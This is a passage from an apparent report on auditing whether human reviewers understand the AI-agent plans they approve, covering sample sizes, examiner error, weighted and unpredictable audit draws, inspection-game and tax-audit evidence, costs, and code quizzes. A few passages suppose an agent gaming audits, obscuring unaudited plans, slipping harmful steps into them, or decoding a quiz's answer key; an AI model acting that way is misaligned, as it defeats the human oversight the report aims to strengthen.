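| Failures allowed | Audits at 90% confidence (GAO) | Audits at 95% confidence |
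|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 |
| 1 | 78 | 93 |
| 2 | 105 | 124 |
| 3 | 132 | 153 |
| 4 | 158 | 181 |

With 124 audits and two failures allowed, an organisation with a 1% failure rate would pass 87% of the time, while one with a 5% failure rate would still pass only about 5% of the time. The extra audits mainly protect the organisation from a false alarm. The PCAOB regards false alarms as a matter of efficiency, because they usually lead to further work that corrects the mistake, whereas false reassurance undermines the audit.

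The organisation has to choose a row of the table before it starts, because extending the sample after a failure gives it a second chance to pass. If the true failure rate is 5%, a plan that requires no failures in 59 approvals gives false reassurance 4.8% of the time. If the organisation draws 34 more approvals after one failure, and passes with one failure in 93, the rate of false reassurance rises to 7.5%. A further extension to 124 after a second failure raises it to 9.3%. GAO generally advises against extending a sample unless the auditor planned for it in advance, and tells auditors not to reuse the table for the enlarged sample.

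An organisation may also want to dismiss a failure as a one-off, perhaps because the reviewer was ill that week. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international standard, allows auditors to treat a deviation as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances". They must do extra work to establish with a high degree of certainty that the deviation is not representative of the other items. This rule is sensible for approvals too, because reviewers approve many plans while tired, ill or busy, and failures in those approvals count towards the failure rate.

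Audits that never take place need a rule as well. Under the British and Irish standards, auditors must count an item as a deviation if they can't examine it or find a suitable alternative test. They may replace an item only if the test doesn't apply to it, such as a properly cancelled cheque. Suppose 57 of the 59 audits pass and two reviewers leave the company before theirs. Ignoring the missing audits gives an upper bound of 5.1% on the failure rate, and counting them as failures gives 10.3%. Counting them as failures is harsh on the organisation, but it removes the incentive to let difficult audits lapse. In the scheme Bodkin and colleagues propose, an audit whose meeting misses its deadline is "Unable to Assess" and gets no grade, so an organisation would need a rule like this to include such audits in a failure rate.

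### When examiners make mistakes

The only uncertainty considered so far comes from drawing a random sample. Auditors call this sampling risk, the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion from an examination of every item. Every other source of error, including an auditor's failure to recognise a problem in a document, is called non-sampling risk. The PCAOB says that good planning and supervision can make non-sampling risk negligible. That may be reasonable for audits of invoices, but nobody has shown that it holds for oral examinations of what a reviewer understood.

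Vets and epidemiologists have worked on this problem for longer, because they often have to show that a herd or a region is free of a disease using tests that sometimes give the wrong answer. As *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains, only a perfect test of every individual could prove that a disease is absent. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives a formula for samples with an imperfect test, and the same formula works for audits. An audit can fail because the reviewer did not understand the plan and the examiner noticed, or because the reviewer did understand it and the examiner was wrong. With audit sensitivity s and false-failure rate α, the chance that a randomly drawn audit fails is

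f × s + (1 − f) × α

Suppose first that the examiner never fails anyone unfairly but catches only 80% of the reviewers who did not understand. If the true rate of such reviewers is the tolerable 5%, each audit has a 4% chance of failing. The organisation then needs 74 clean audits to support the bound, up from 59. The new number is roughly the original divided by the fraction of these reviewers the examiner catches. If the examiner caught only a third of them, as could happen when each had misunderstood a single part of a complicated plan, the organisation would need 179.

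This correction works only if the organisation knows s, which it will usually have to guess. If it assumes 0.8 and the true figure is 0.5, its 74 clean audits support a bound of 7.9% instead of 5%. More audits by the same examiner would not reveal the mistake.

False failures are a bigger problem. With a false-failure rate of 3%, 74 audits would produce about two failures on average even if every reviewer had understood every plan, and only about one such organisation in ten would have no failures. The organisation therefore has to allow some failures and distinguish the 3% failure rate expected when nobody is rubber-stamping from the 6.85% expected when f is 5%. It would need about 280 audits, with up to 12 failures allowed, to keep the risk of false reassurance near 5% and still let a faultless organisation pass about nine times in ten.

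*Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* sets thresholds of this kind for tapeworm infections. To be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of people are infected, health officials who test 500 people must find fewer than 15 positives. For pigs, the limit is fewer than eight, because the pig test gives fewer false positives. If officials overestimate the number of false positives, they set the threshold too high and may declare an infected region clear. Similarly, an organisation that attributes too many failed audits to examiner error could conclude that its reviewers understand the plans they approve when too many do not.

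Reducing false failures might be better than paying for 280 audits. For example, a second examiner could check every failed audit against a recording of the meeting. If this cut the false-failure rate to 0.5%, a faultless organisation would get 74 clean audits about 69% of the time. The second examiner would probably overturn some deserved failures too, which would lower s.

### Measuring the rate

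Estimating f takes a much larger sample than checking whether it is below a limit. In an example from Stevenson (2021), *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, a vet expects about 15% of cattle to have signs of past brucellosis infection and wants to estimate the percentage to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The vet has to test 545 animals, assuming a perfect test.

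For a large population, the formula is approximately n = 1.96² × f(1 − f) ÷ e², where e is the margin of error. If the organisation with 2,000 approvals expects f to be about 5% and wants a margin of 2 percentage points, the formula gives 457 audits. That is a substantial part of the population, so correcting for population size reduces the number to 372. With the same correction, a margin of 1 point would require 955 audits, almost half of all approvals.

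Measuring a change also takes many audits. Suppose the organisation trains its reviewers and hopes to cut the failure rate from 10% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement with a standard statistical test, it would need about 430 audits before the training and 430 after, if it drew them from a large number of approvals. With 17 audits a quarter, the number of failures could easily fall from two to none by luck. Bodkin and colleagues want some audits to be chosen at random so that organisations can follow trends, and they acknowledge that this requires a sufficient budget.

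### One reviewer or one team

A clean sample of 59 supports a claim about the 2,000 approvals as a whole, but it does not show that each reviewer's failure rate is below 5%. If 5% of the approvals are bad, those 100 could be spread evenly across the 20 reviewers, five each, or they could all come from one reviewer who approved 100 plans without reading them while the other 19 understood everything. The chance of at least one failed audit is about 95% in both cases, because every approval is equally likely to be selected. The organisation should respond very differently to the two cases, but a single failed audit does not show which one it faces.

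The 59 audits come to about three per reviewer. If a reviewer approves a large number of plans and passes all three audits, the upper bound on their failure rate is still 63%. If a reviewer did not understand 10 of the 100 plans, three audits have only a 27% chance of including at least one of those ten.

To support a separate 5% bound for each reviewer, the organisation has to treat each set of 100 approvals as its own population. At the tolerable rate, five of the 100 would be bad. Auditors who draw 44 approvals have a 5.1% chance of missing all five, and drawing 45 lowers that chance to 4.6%. Each reviewer therefore needs 45 clean audits, or 900 in total, which is 45% of all approvals. The number per reviewer is below 59 because auditing nearly half of the reviewer's approvals leaves fewer that could contain undetected bad ones. IAASA notes that sampling may be less efficient than other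 methods in small populations.

Even 900 audits would support a claim only about this quarter's plans. To judge a reviewer's general habits, the organisation would have to treat the 100 plans as a sample of everything that person might approve, and it would again need 59 audits per reviewer, or 1,180 in all.

Auditing 45 of each reviewer's 100 approvals would also be an unfair and unreliable way to certify people. A reviewer who understood 99 of the 100 plans would have a 45% chance of failing an audit, because that is the chance that the sample would include the one plan they didn't understand. If all 20 reviewers had failure rates of exactly 5%, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of them passed every audit by luck. The organisation could allow some failures, but then it would have to audit even more of each reviewer's work.

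Sampling by team is a possible compromise. If the 20 reviewers work in four teams of five, each team approves 500 plans and needs 56 clean audits for its own 5% bound, or 224 across the organisation. GAO lets auditors treat several locations as one population if their controls are part of one overall system. Otherwise, each location needs its own sample. To decide, auditors weigh how uniform the controls are, how far local staff can change them, how much central oversight there is, and whether anyone needs a separate conclusion for each location. By the same reasoning, four teams with one review procedure and similar plans could share a sample, but a team with its own deadlines and approval rules probably should not.

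Clustering causes a different problem if the auditors sample reviewers instead of approvals. To save time learning about different projects, they might pick six of the 20 reviewers at random and audit 10 plans from each. If one reviewer rubber-stamps everything and the other 19 understand every plan, these 60 audits have only a 30% chance of including that reviewer. Sixty approvals drawn at random from all 2,000 would have about a 95% chance of including a failure. The table from Bodkin and colleagues assumes that failures are independent across the sampled contributions, which can easily be false when several come from the same person.

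Stevenson corrects estimates from clustered samples using the design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ. The number of audits per reviewer is b, and ρ measures how similar one reviewer's results are to each other, from 0 (no more alike than results from different reviewers) to 1 (identical). With 10 audits per reviewer and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 60 audits give about as much information as 60/3.7 ≈ 16 independent ones. Nobody has published a value of ρ for failures to understand AI plans, but it could be high because reviewers differ in habits, workload and expertise.

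If two failures in a pooled sample come from the same team, the organisation can look for what they have in common. The FRC suggests that auditors may identify every item that shares a feature with the deviations, such as location or type of transaction, and extend their tests to those items. The organisation could then draw a separate sample from that team's approvals. It should keep those results apart from the original sample, because adding extra audits from a team it already suspects would exaggerate the overall failure rate.

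## Choosing which approvals to audit and when to audit more

The sample sizes above assume that every approval has the same chance of being audited. An organisation may want to give some approvals a higher chance, because the plan could do more damage or the reviewer seems to have rushed. It can still estimate its failure rate as long as it gives every approval some chance of selection and records that chance.

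### Ways to draw the sample

The simplest design gives every approval the same chance of being audited. If the organisation with 20 reviewers and 2,000 approvals a quarter draws 60 approvals this way, each reviewer has about a 4% chance of having none of their approvals audited. In a typical quarter, the auditors will miss about one of the 20 reviewers.

A stratified sample avoids such gaps. The organisation sorts approvals into groups, called strata, by reviewer or team, and draws some from each, for example three per reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues suggest organisational units as possible strata.

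The organisation can also give approvals a higher chance of being audited if their plans could do more damage. Financial auditors often sample invoices in proportion to their dollar value, so they are ten times as likely to pick a $10,000 invoice as a $1,000 one. Approvals have no dollar value, so someone other than the reviewer or the agent has to score the damage each plan could do.

Suppose 1,900 routine plans score 1 each and 100 database migrations score 19 each. The two groups have the same total score, so a sample of 60 would contain about 30 of each. If reviewers understood every plan except 20 of the migrations, about 6 of the 60 audits would fail. This 10% failure rate matches those 20 migrations' share of the total potential damage, but they make up only 1% of approvals. The organisation has to decide which of the two percentages its tolerable rate refers to.

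Finally, auditors can target approvals that show warning signs, such as a very short review time. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using logs of people's exchanges with agents to see how often and how long people inspected the output, whether they asked probing questions and how much they revised the documentation. They expect auditors to need such cues to find problems early when failures are rare. Most of these measures are untested, and a reviewer who learns that auditors look at review time can leave the plan open without reading it.

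### Correcting for unequal chances

A sample of only suspicious approvals cannot give the overall failure rate. Suppose reviewers spent less than a minute on 200 of the 2,000 plans, and failed to understand 30% of those and 2% of the rest. That makes 60 + 36 = 96 bad approvals, a failure rate of 4.8%. If the auditors examine only the quick approvals, about 30% of the audits will fail. They would get the same result if reviewers had understood all the other 1,800 plans, which would make the overall rate 3%, or none of them, which would make it 93%.

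Suppose instead that the auditors draw 40 of the 200 quick approvals and 100 of the 1,800 slower ones. They can expect 12 failures in the first group and 2 in the second. Dividing 14 failures by 140 audits gives 10%, about twice the true rate, because the sample contains too many quick approvals. To correct this, the auditors weight each failure by one over its chance of selection. A quick approval had a 1 in 5 chance, so each failure among them counts as 5. A slower approval had a 1 in 18 chance, so each failure counts as 18:

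(12 × 5 + 2 × 18) ÷ 2,000 = 96 ÷ 2,000 = 4.8%

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. An approval with a 1 in 18 chance of being selected appears in one sample out of 18 on average, and it counts 18 times when it does. Weighting can't correct for approvals that had no chance of being selected.

The mixed design also finds more problems, with about 14 failures compared with about 7 in a simple random sample of 140. Its estimate is more precise too, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points rather than 1.7. These advantages depend on the warning sign, because if quick approvals were no worse than the others, the mixed design would have a standard error of 1.9 points, slightly worse than a simple random sample. The auditors can check by comparing the failure rates in the two groups, and Bodkin and colleagues want organisations to test their warning signs against audit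 results in this way. They also want reports to separate audits drawn for coverage from those prompted by risk.

### Drawing after the approval

Auditors must draw the sample after the plans are approved, so that reviewers can't review carefully only the plans that will be audited. The agent that wrote the plans should not be able to predict the draw either. If it was rewarded in training for getting plans accepted, it might explain clearly the plans it expected to be audited and leave the others obscure. An agent working against its users could put a harmful step in a plan it knew would not be audited.

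The draw also has to be quick, because the examiner should call within an hour or so of the approval. The organisation therefore needs to run a lottery for each approval as it happens, instead of picking 60 from a list at the end of the quarter. A separate system could first record the approval and then combine its serial number with a secret key to produce a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below q, the auditors examine that approval. The organisation should publish a digital fingerprint of the key at the start of the quarter and the key itself at the end. Anyone can then rerun the lottery to check that the auditors did not skip an awkward case, and use the fingerprint to check that the organisation did not switch keys.

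With a separate lottery for each approval, the number of audits varies. A q of 3% gives 60 audits a quarter on average, but in most quarters the number will be between about 45 and 75. An organisation that needs at least 59 audits in nearly every quarter would have to set q at around 3.7%.

The audit odds can be public. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The hospital commits to an audit probability for each record, and the employee sees these probabilities and chooses the most tempting record. The paper compares this openness to cryptography, where a good method stays secure even when everyone knows how it works. In its best solution, each record is either never audited or audited just often enough to make it no more tempting than the one the employee would choose. For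 approvals, this suggests a higher q for long plans, since skipping a long plan saves more time. Busy reviewers may well skip long plans, though few will search for the best plan to skip.

### Reviewers who count audits

A fixed number of audits becomes predictable once reviewers can count them. If the organisation audits exactly three of each reviewer's approvals per quarter, a reviewer who has had three audits in the first month knows there will be no more until the next quarter. Bodkin and colleagues propose a budget for the auditors and a limit on the time that any unit must spend on audits. That limit could create the same problem if reviewers knew it.

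The mathematician Melvin Dresher described this situation as a game in which an inspector has m inspections to use over n periods. The inspectee sees each visit and can choose a period in which to break the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends the game to an inspectee who may break the rules several times, with a different gain each time. The inspector does not find out about violations in periods without an inspection, and the game ends when an inspection catches one.

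In von Stengel's solution for a game with three periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain from an undetected violation, the inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/4. If the inspection is still unused, the inspector visits in the second period with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the third. The overall chances are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The inspector tends to wait because an early visit leaves the inspectee free to commit violations undetected for the rest of the game. If the only penalty were that the game ended, the three periods would have equal chances.

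These probabilities depend only on the size of the penalty and the numbers of periods and inspections left, so the inspector does not need to know how many violations the inspectee plans. If the inspector publicly commits to these probabilities, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as an inspection remains, and then breaks them at every opportunity. In the three-period example, this leaves an average of 0.75 periods in which the inspectee can break the rules without risking inspection.

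Suppose a reviewer approves 20 plans a month and knows that the auditors will examine exactly two, chosen at random. On average, six approvals will come after the second audit. A reviewer who reads carefully until then and approves the rest without reading them will pass every audit, however many months the scheme runs, while failing to understand 30% of the plans.

Von Stengel suggests replacing the fixed number of inspections with an overall frequency and a public randomisation device. If each approval has an independent 10% chance of being audited, the reviewer still has two audits a month on average, and the twentieth approval is as likely to be audited as the first. The drawback is that the burden is uneven, with no audits in 12% of months and five or more in 4%. A stratified design can work in the same way if the organisation fixes the odds for each reviewer instead of the number of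 audits.

People notice patterns in audits. Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2009), in *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies*, had 120 business students file imaginary tax returns for 60 rounds, with real money depending on the result. Each student was audited nine times. One group was audited every second round up to round 18, and its members paid about 17% less in taxes and fines than the average for the other groups. The researchers think these students worked out the pattern.

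### Just after an audit

When audits are chosen by lottery, a recent audit doesn't make another one less likely, but people may behave as if it does. When Kastlunger and colleagues spread the nine audits randomly over the 60 rounds, students were less likely to pay their full tax in the round after an audit. This is called the bomb-crater effect, after First World War soldiers who are said to have sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second bomb was unlikely to land in the same place. A reviewer who has just been audited might feel safe and skim the next few plans.

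*Misperception of chance and loss repair* (Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger, 2007) describes two competing explanations for why people pay less after an audit. They may wrongly believe that another audit is unlikely so soon, or they may be trying to win back the money they were fined. Kastlunger and colleagues found more support for the first explanation. Among students who had paid in full when the audit came, and so had no fine to recover, 53% paid less in the next round, compared with 37% of those who had cheated. But the two groups are not directly comparable, because students who had paid in full could only change their payments by reducing them, while cheats who had paid nothing could not pay less.

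Mittone, Panebianco and Santoro (2016), in *The Bomb-Crater Effect of Tax Audits*, asked 144 students to estimate the audit risk in every round. Even those who revised their estimates correctly paid less after an audit, so misjudged odds cannot fully explain the drop. Mittone and colleagues suggest that people may calculate the odds correctly but then act on feelings caused by the audit.

Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, question how much compliance falls after an audit. In one of their groups, 85 people had a 10% chance of an audit in each round. After an audit, the share of income they declared fell by 13.2 percentage points and their estimate of the audit risk fell by 4.3 points, even though the experimenters repeated the true figure every round and paid for accurate estimates. When Kasper and Rablen corrected for people who were already declaring everything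 or nothing, and so could move in only one direction, the 13.2-point fall became a 7.3-point rise.

The correction excludes everyone who was fully honest in the round of the audit, and their declarations fell afterwards by 28 points on average. These people matter most in an organisation where most reviewers pass their audits. Some of that fall would probably have happened without an audit, since another experiment that Kasper and Rablen cite found that people declare less after a fully honest round whether or not they were audited.

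Studies of real taxpayers mostly find that compliance rises or stays the same after an audit. However, tax authorities usually audit people they suspect, and both sides learn from the audit. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) list what taxpayers learn about the authority's ability to detect cheating among the reasons their behaviour changes. In Kasper and Alm's laboratory study, *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, effective audits raised later compliance and ineffective ones lowered it. This may be the most relevant result for deep audits, because a reviewer who bluffs through one learns that bluffing works. Low audit sensitivity may therefore encourage rubber-stamping as well as hide it.

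Kastlunger and colleagues found a possible remedy. Two groups had three audits in a row at the start of their audit period and two in a row later, and their members became more likely to pay in full after an audit. In a second experiment, two in a row seemed to be enough to prevent the drop. An organisation could give new reviewers two audits in quick succession, or double q for a reviewer's next ten approvals after any audit and adjust the weights. Nobody has tested either idea on people who approve AI plans, but both would be easy to try.

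### Spreading audits evenly or concentrating them

An organisation that spreads a small number of audits evenly across its reviewers could audit each of them too rarely to make anyone read carefully. Suppose that each of 20 reviewers reads carefully only if at least 10% of their approvals are audited, and that the organisation can audit only 4% of all approvals. If it audits every reviewer at 4%, none of them will read carefully. If it instead picks eight reviewers at random, tells them that their rate is 10% this month, and audits nobody else, those eight will.

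Economists who study policing call a similar tactic a random crackdown. The police concentrate on a group that is no more suspect than any other and announce it beforehand, as with some drink-driving checkpoints. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares telling drivers where the police are with telling pupils what is on an exam. If police are few, announcing their locations at least prevents speeding there, but if police are plentiful, or the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding, secrecy makes drivers obey the law everywhere. Pupils who find learning difficult learn more if they know what is on the exam, while those who learn easily learn more if they don't.

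Concentrating audits on some reviewers is therefore better only when the organisation cannot audit everyone often enough to change their behaviour. In the example, an organisation that could audit 10% of approvals should audit all 20 reviewers at the same rate.

Real reviewers will differ, so a mixture of audit rates may be best. Suppose ten of the 20 reviewers are careful at an audit rate of 2% and the other ten only at 10%, and the organisation cannot tell them apart. A uniform rate of 4% makes ten reviewers careful. Auditing eight reviewers at 10% and nobody else makes eight careful. With the same number of audits, the organisation could audit five reviewers, chosen at random, at 10% and the other 15 at 2%, which would make 12.5 careful on average. Every approval would still have some chance of being audited, so the organisation could still estimate f. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026)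 show in a related model, in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, that even the best uniform rate deters only part of a mixed population, so some remaining cheating does not mean that the rate is wrong.

Concentrating audits on certain approvals fails if reviewers can avoid them. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where police stations either kept a drink-driving checkpoint at the best location or moved it among three locations. In the trial, moving checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers learned where the checkpoints were. Reviewers could similarly avoid audits concentrated on one type of plan or one day of the week, by relabelling plans or approving them on another day. Auditing randomly chosen reviewers more heavily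 is harder to avoid, provided that they cannot pass plans to colleagues outside the chosen group.

### Raising and lowering the rate

Manufacturers and regulators have long used fixed rules for changing how much they inspect. ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting batches of goods by sample, has normal, tightened and reduced inspection. Inspectors move from normal to tightened inspection as soon as two batches fail within five in a row, and go back when five in a row pass. Tightened inspection usually keeps the same sample size but allows fewer defects. After a long good record, inspectors may move to reduced inspection, which usually uses a sample about two-fifths as large as normal. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, inspectors stop accepting goods until the supplier has fixed the problem.

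The required rate of random drug testing for American lorry and bus drivers depends on how many past tests were positive. Each year, employers must carry out random tests equal in number to at least 50% of their driver positions. The federal regulator may lower this rate to 25% if fewer than 1% of tests were positive in each of two consecutive years, and must restore it to 50% after any year in which at least 1% were positive. It lowered the rate in 2016 and raised it again in 2020.

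A 1% trigger works for an industry that carries out many tests, but with 59 audits a quarter, a single failure would set it off. An organisation with a true failure rate of 1% would then tighten inspection in 45% of quarters. Waiting for two failures in a quarter would reduce that to 12%. This second rule seems better for routine use, although it would miss a rise to 5% in one quarter out of five.

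Both official rules make it easier to increase inspection than to reduce it, and some experimental evidence supports being cautious about reductions. In the first experiment by Kastlunger and colleagues, one group had all nine audits in the first 20 rounds. The group's average payments, out of a possible 200, fell from 144 in rounds 11–20 to 71 in the last ten rounds. In the second experiment, the researchers moved one audit to round 31, and payments stayed high for longer. Reduced inspection should therefore still include occasional audits.

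An audit rate that responds to reviewers' behaviour may deter carelessness no better than a fixed rate. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models people who may lie to obtain a benefit, and compares an authority that fixes its audit probabilities in advance with one that varies them according to the overall pattern of claims. Under the paper's assumptions, the flexible authority does no better, partly because no single applicant can affect the overall pattern. Reviewers in a large organisation are in much the same position, because one person's carelessness hardly changes everyone's audit rate.

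Tying the audit rate to a person's own behaviour may have more effect. When Kasper and Rablen audited the 10% of participants who declared the least, instead of a random sample, compliance after an audit rose by 19.2 points. But their participants could see that declaring more would help them avoid the next audit. Reviewers will have a similar reason to understand plans better only if the warning signs that trigger audits track understanding. Otherwise, they will learn to avoid the warning signs without understanding the plans any better.

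More auditing also means that more reviewers will fail an audit even though they understood the plan. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that, when audits can wrongly accuse honest people, society benefits most from just enough auditing to deter cheating, and the benefit declines with any more.

### Looking back after a failed audit

Bodkin and colleagues expect a detected failure to trigger closer scrutiny, and the same reviewer's earlier approvals are an obvious place to start. Auditing ten more of them would usually show whether failures are spread across all reviewers or come mainly from this one. If every reviewer misunderstood five plans out of 100, all ten would have a 65% chance of passing, and the chance of two or more failing would be 5%. If this reviewer rubber-stamped everything, a competent examiner would fail all ten.

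A look-back also makes habitual rubber-stamping riskier. Suppose q is 3%, examiners catch every failure, and each failure leads to audits of the reviewer's previous ten approvals. If a reviewer never reads the plans, the chance that auditors eventually examine any given approval rises from 3% to 28%, because they would examine it if they drew it or any of the next ten. If a reviewer skipped only one plan, the chance that auditors examine that approval stays at 3%. Kastlunger and colleagues describe an earlier tax experiment by Alm, Cronshaw and McKee that included a similar rule, which triggered audits of detected cheats' past returns. Rules that responded to people's behaviour prevented more evasion than random audits, although the most effective was a cut-off that selected the lowest payments.

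Older approvals are harder to audit fairly because reviewers forget. The examiners should start with the most recent approvals and ask a few of the reviewer's colleagues similar questions about plans they approved around the same time. If the colleagues also struggle, forgetting may explain much of the result. For older plans that could still do harm, a second person should review the plan itself, because testing the first reviewer's memory will not make the plan safe.

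The organisation should have a second examiner confirm the failure before it starts a look-back. Otherwise one mistaken verdict would lead to ten more audits of a reviewer who had understood the plan. If the false-failure rate is 3%, there is a 26% chance that those audits would produce at least one more false failure.

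## What audits cost, and the alternative of a quick check on everything

Every deep audit takes time from an examiner, who has to learn the plan well enough to ask about it, and from a reviewer, who could be reviewing something else. If the plan waits for the result, the audit also delays the work. This time and delay limit how many audits an organisation can run, and they are the main argument for giving everyone a short test instead.

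### The hours in an audit

Suppose a careful review takes 3 hours, so the 20 reviewers in the earlier example spend 6,000 hours a quarter on their 2,000 plans. Suppose also that an audit takes 10 hours of staff time: 6 for the examiner to prepare, 1.5 each for the examiner and the reviewer to meet, and 1 for the examiner to work on the report. Six hours of preparation is reasonable because the examiner has to read the plan at least as carefully as the reviewer should have, check the code it affects and decide what to ask.

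The 59 audits that support a 5% limit then take 590 hours, which adds about 10% to the time spent on review. Examiners account for about 500 of those hours, roughly one full-time job. Each reviewer gives up about four and a half hours a quarter. More ambitious aims cost much more:

| Aim | Audits | Hours | Share of review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a 5% limit, no failures allowed | 59 | 590 | 10% |
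| Support a 5% limit, two failures allowed | 124 | 1,240 | 21% |
| Measure the failure rate to within 2 points | 372 | 3,720 | 62% |
| Support a 5% limit for each reviewer | 900 | 9,000 | 150% |
| Audit every approval | 2,000 | 20,000 | 333% |

Audits add a smaller percentage to review time in large organisations, because the number of audits needed hardly depends on the number of approvals. With 20,000 approvals, 59 audits add 1% to review time, but an organisation with 200 approvals still needs 51 audits, which add 85%. The percentage is also higher when reviews are short. If a careful review took 30 minutes, the 59 audits would add 59%, although simpler plans would probably need less preparation.

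Real audits may take longer than 10 hours. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that their proposed pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit. Two full-time auditors would spend about two weeks learning how the company works, then complete two audits a week together. Their hours include monitoring the whole research department and reading about work that they decide not to audit. The company's own staff would spend about 150 hours, including 132 hours for four people to attend each ninety-minute meeting. The staff estimate excludes the time needed to bring the auditors in and give them access to internal systems.

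A single plan is much smaller than a research contribution made of hundreds of code changes, and one examiner could handle it, so 10 hours is plausible, but it is only an assumption. At 45 hours each, 59 audits would add 44% to review time. Bodkin and colleagues would count preparation time as a success in their pilot if it stayed within budget for at least 90% of audits.

A failed audit adds 100 hours for a look-back at ten earlier approvals, plus the second examiner's time and any appeal. The largest burden may be the pause in releases after a failure. The pilot would not measure that burden, because the company would not have to stop anything.

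The 10% figure also depends on reviewers already spending three hours on each plan. If they have been skimming half the plans in ten minutes each, reading those properly would take about 2,800 more hours a quarter, nearly five times as long as the audits. Reviewers may not have that time. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write. If reviewers are that short of time, audits may mainly reveal the shortage, which the organisation can fix only by adding reviewers or approving fewer plans.

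### Audits before and after the plan runs

A blocking audit holds the plan until the reviewer passes, while a later audit lets the plan start at once and examines the reviewer while it runs or afterwards.

If each blocked plan waits two working days, the average delay across all 2,000 plans is only about half an hour, but 59 teams each lose two days. Waiting does not in itself reduce the number of plans the organisation completes in a quarter, provided people have other work to do, but the hours spent on audits do, whether or not the audits block anything. If the examiners come from among the 20 reviewers, who may be the only people with the right expertise, audits take 590 of the reviewers' 6,000 hours, and they review about 1,800 plans instead of 2,000. With separate examiners, the reviewers lose only 89 hours, or about 30 plans. If the reviewers had to audit every plan as well as review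 it, they would complete about 460.

Blocking audits also need examiners with spare time, because randomly selected plans arrive in bunches. One full-time examiner has about 520 working hours a quarter, and 59 audits would fill 96% of them. If that workload continued, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of almost three weeks before the examiner started a plan's audit. With two examiners sharing the queue, the average wait would be under two hours.

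Blocking a random sample of approved plans until they are audited prevents little harm directly. If reviewers failed to understand 5% of the plans they approved and examiners caught 80% of those they examined, blocking audits would stop two or three of the 100 plans approved without understanding. If 2% of plans were harmful, the audits would stop a harmful one about once every five years. An organisation that wants to hold back dangerous plans should select plans by the damage they could do and hold all the ones it selects.

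Holding a plan until it has been audited also puts pressure on the examiner. Bodkin and colleagues warn that managers may push internal auditors not to report bad findings when a release is due. Their scheme stops releases only after a failure or a missed meeting, which seems a good rule for plans with reversible effects. If a plan has one irreversible step, the agent could do everything else and wait for the audit before taking that step.

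In both kinds of audit, the examiner should call within an hour or so of the approval but needs about six hours to prepare. The examiner could start with a ten-minute recorded call in which the reviewer explains the plan and its main risks, then hold the full meeting a day or two later and compare the two accounts.

### Quizzes and videos

The easiest check to run on every change is a quiz that software writes from the change itself. *PR Quiz*, by the developer dkamm, offers a tool that starts when a reviewer approves a pull request. An OpenAI model writes multiple-choice questions about the code, and by default the reviewer has three attempts and ten minutes to pass. The tool skips changes of fewer than 100 lines. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, by IslandBytes, describes a tool that tests the person who wrote the change instead of the reviewer. Anthropic's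 Claude writes three multiple-choice questions, and the developer must answer all three correctly before merging the code but can retry without limit.

IslandBytes puts the typical cost at 5 to 10 cents per pull request, or $100 to $200 a quarter for 2,000 approvals. People's time would cost far more, because 2,000 five-minute quizzes would take 167 hours, over a quarter of the time needed for 59 deep audits.

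A quiz may make people look at the change, but they can pass without understanding it. The right answer is among the options shown, so they can guess. If each of three questions has four options, a guesser will get all three right one time in 64, and with unlimited retries will eventually pass. The IslandBytes tool also keeps its answer key in the pull request, in a hidden comment written in base64. Base64 represents data as text without encrypting it, so anyone can decode the key in seconds, including the agent that wrote the code. In the discussion of dkamm's announcement, *A GitHub Action that quizzes you on a pull request*, several people expected developers to have AI answer the questions, and another pointed out that a pull request could remove the quiz.

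The quiz can only cover the material given to the model. dkamm's tool uses the code changes and comments, so its questions may miss effects on other parts of the system. The 100-line threshold exempts a one-line change to a password check, which could do more damage than a thousand lines of new tests. Neither developer reports how often the quiz stops someone who did not understand the change.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a longer universal check for 2027. The organisers worry that AI tools let people write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that these authors won't be able to answer basic questions at the conference. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* therefore requires every submission to have a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asks for a video of 20 to 30 minutes that shows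 the author speaking. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to generate the talk, and the organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn.

The public list from STOC has 1,665 submissions, so the videos would run for between 555 and 833 hours. If the 99 members of the programme committee divided them equally, each would watch six to eight hours. Nobody has to watch any of the videos, but the organisers expect them to be particularly useful when a reviewer suspects that the authors do not understand an AI-written paper. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

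This arrangement puts most of the work on the authors. Huiberts (2026), in *The STOC Video*, reports spending half a week on a polished video for the previous conference, although the 2027 rules do not require polish. Authors also face no follow-up questions, so they can rehearse or read out an explanation that an AI system wrote. However, the video records what the author could explain at the time, and the committee spends time on it only when there is a reason to.

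### Examiners that cost almost nothing

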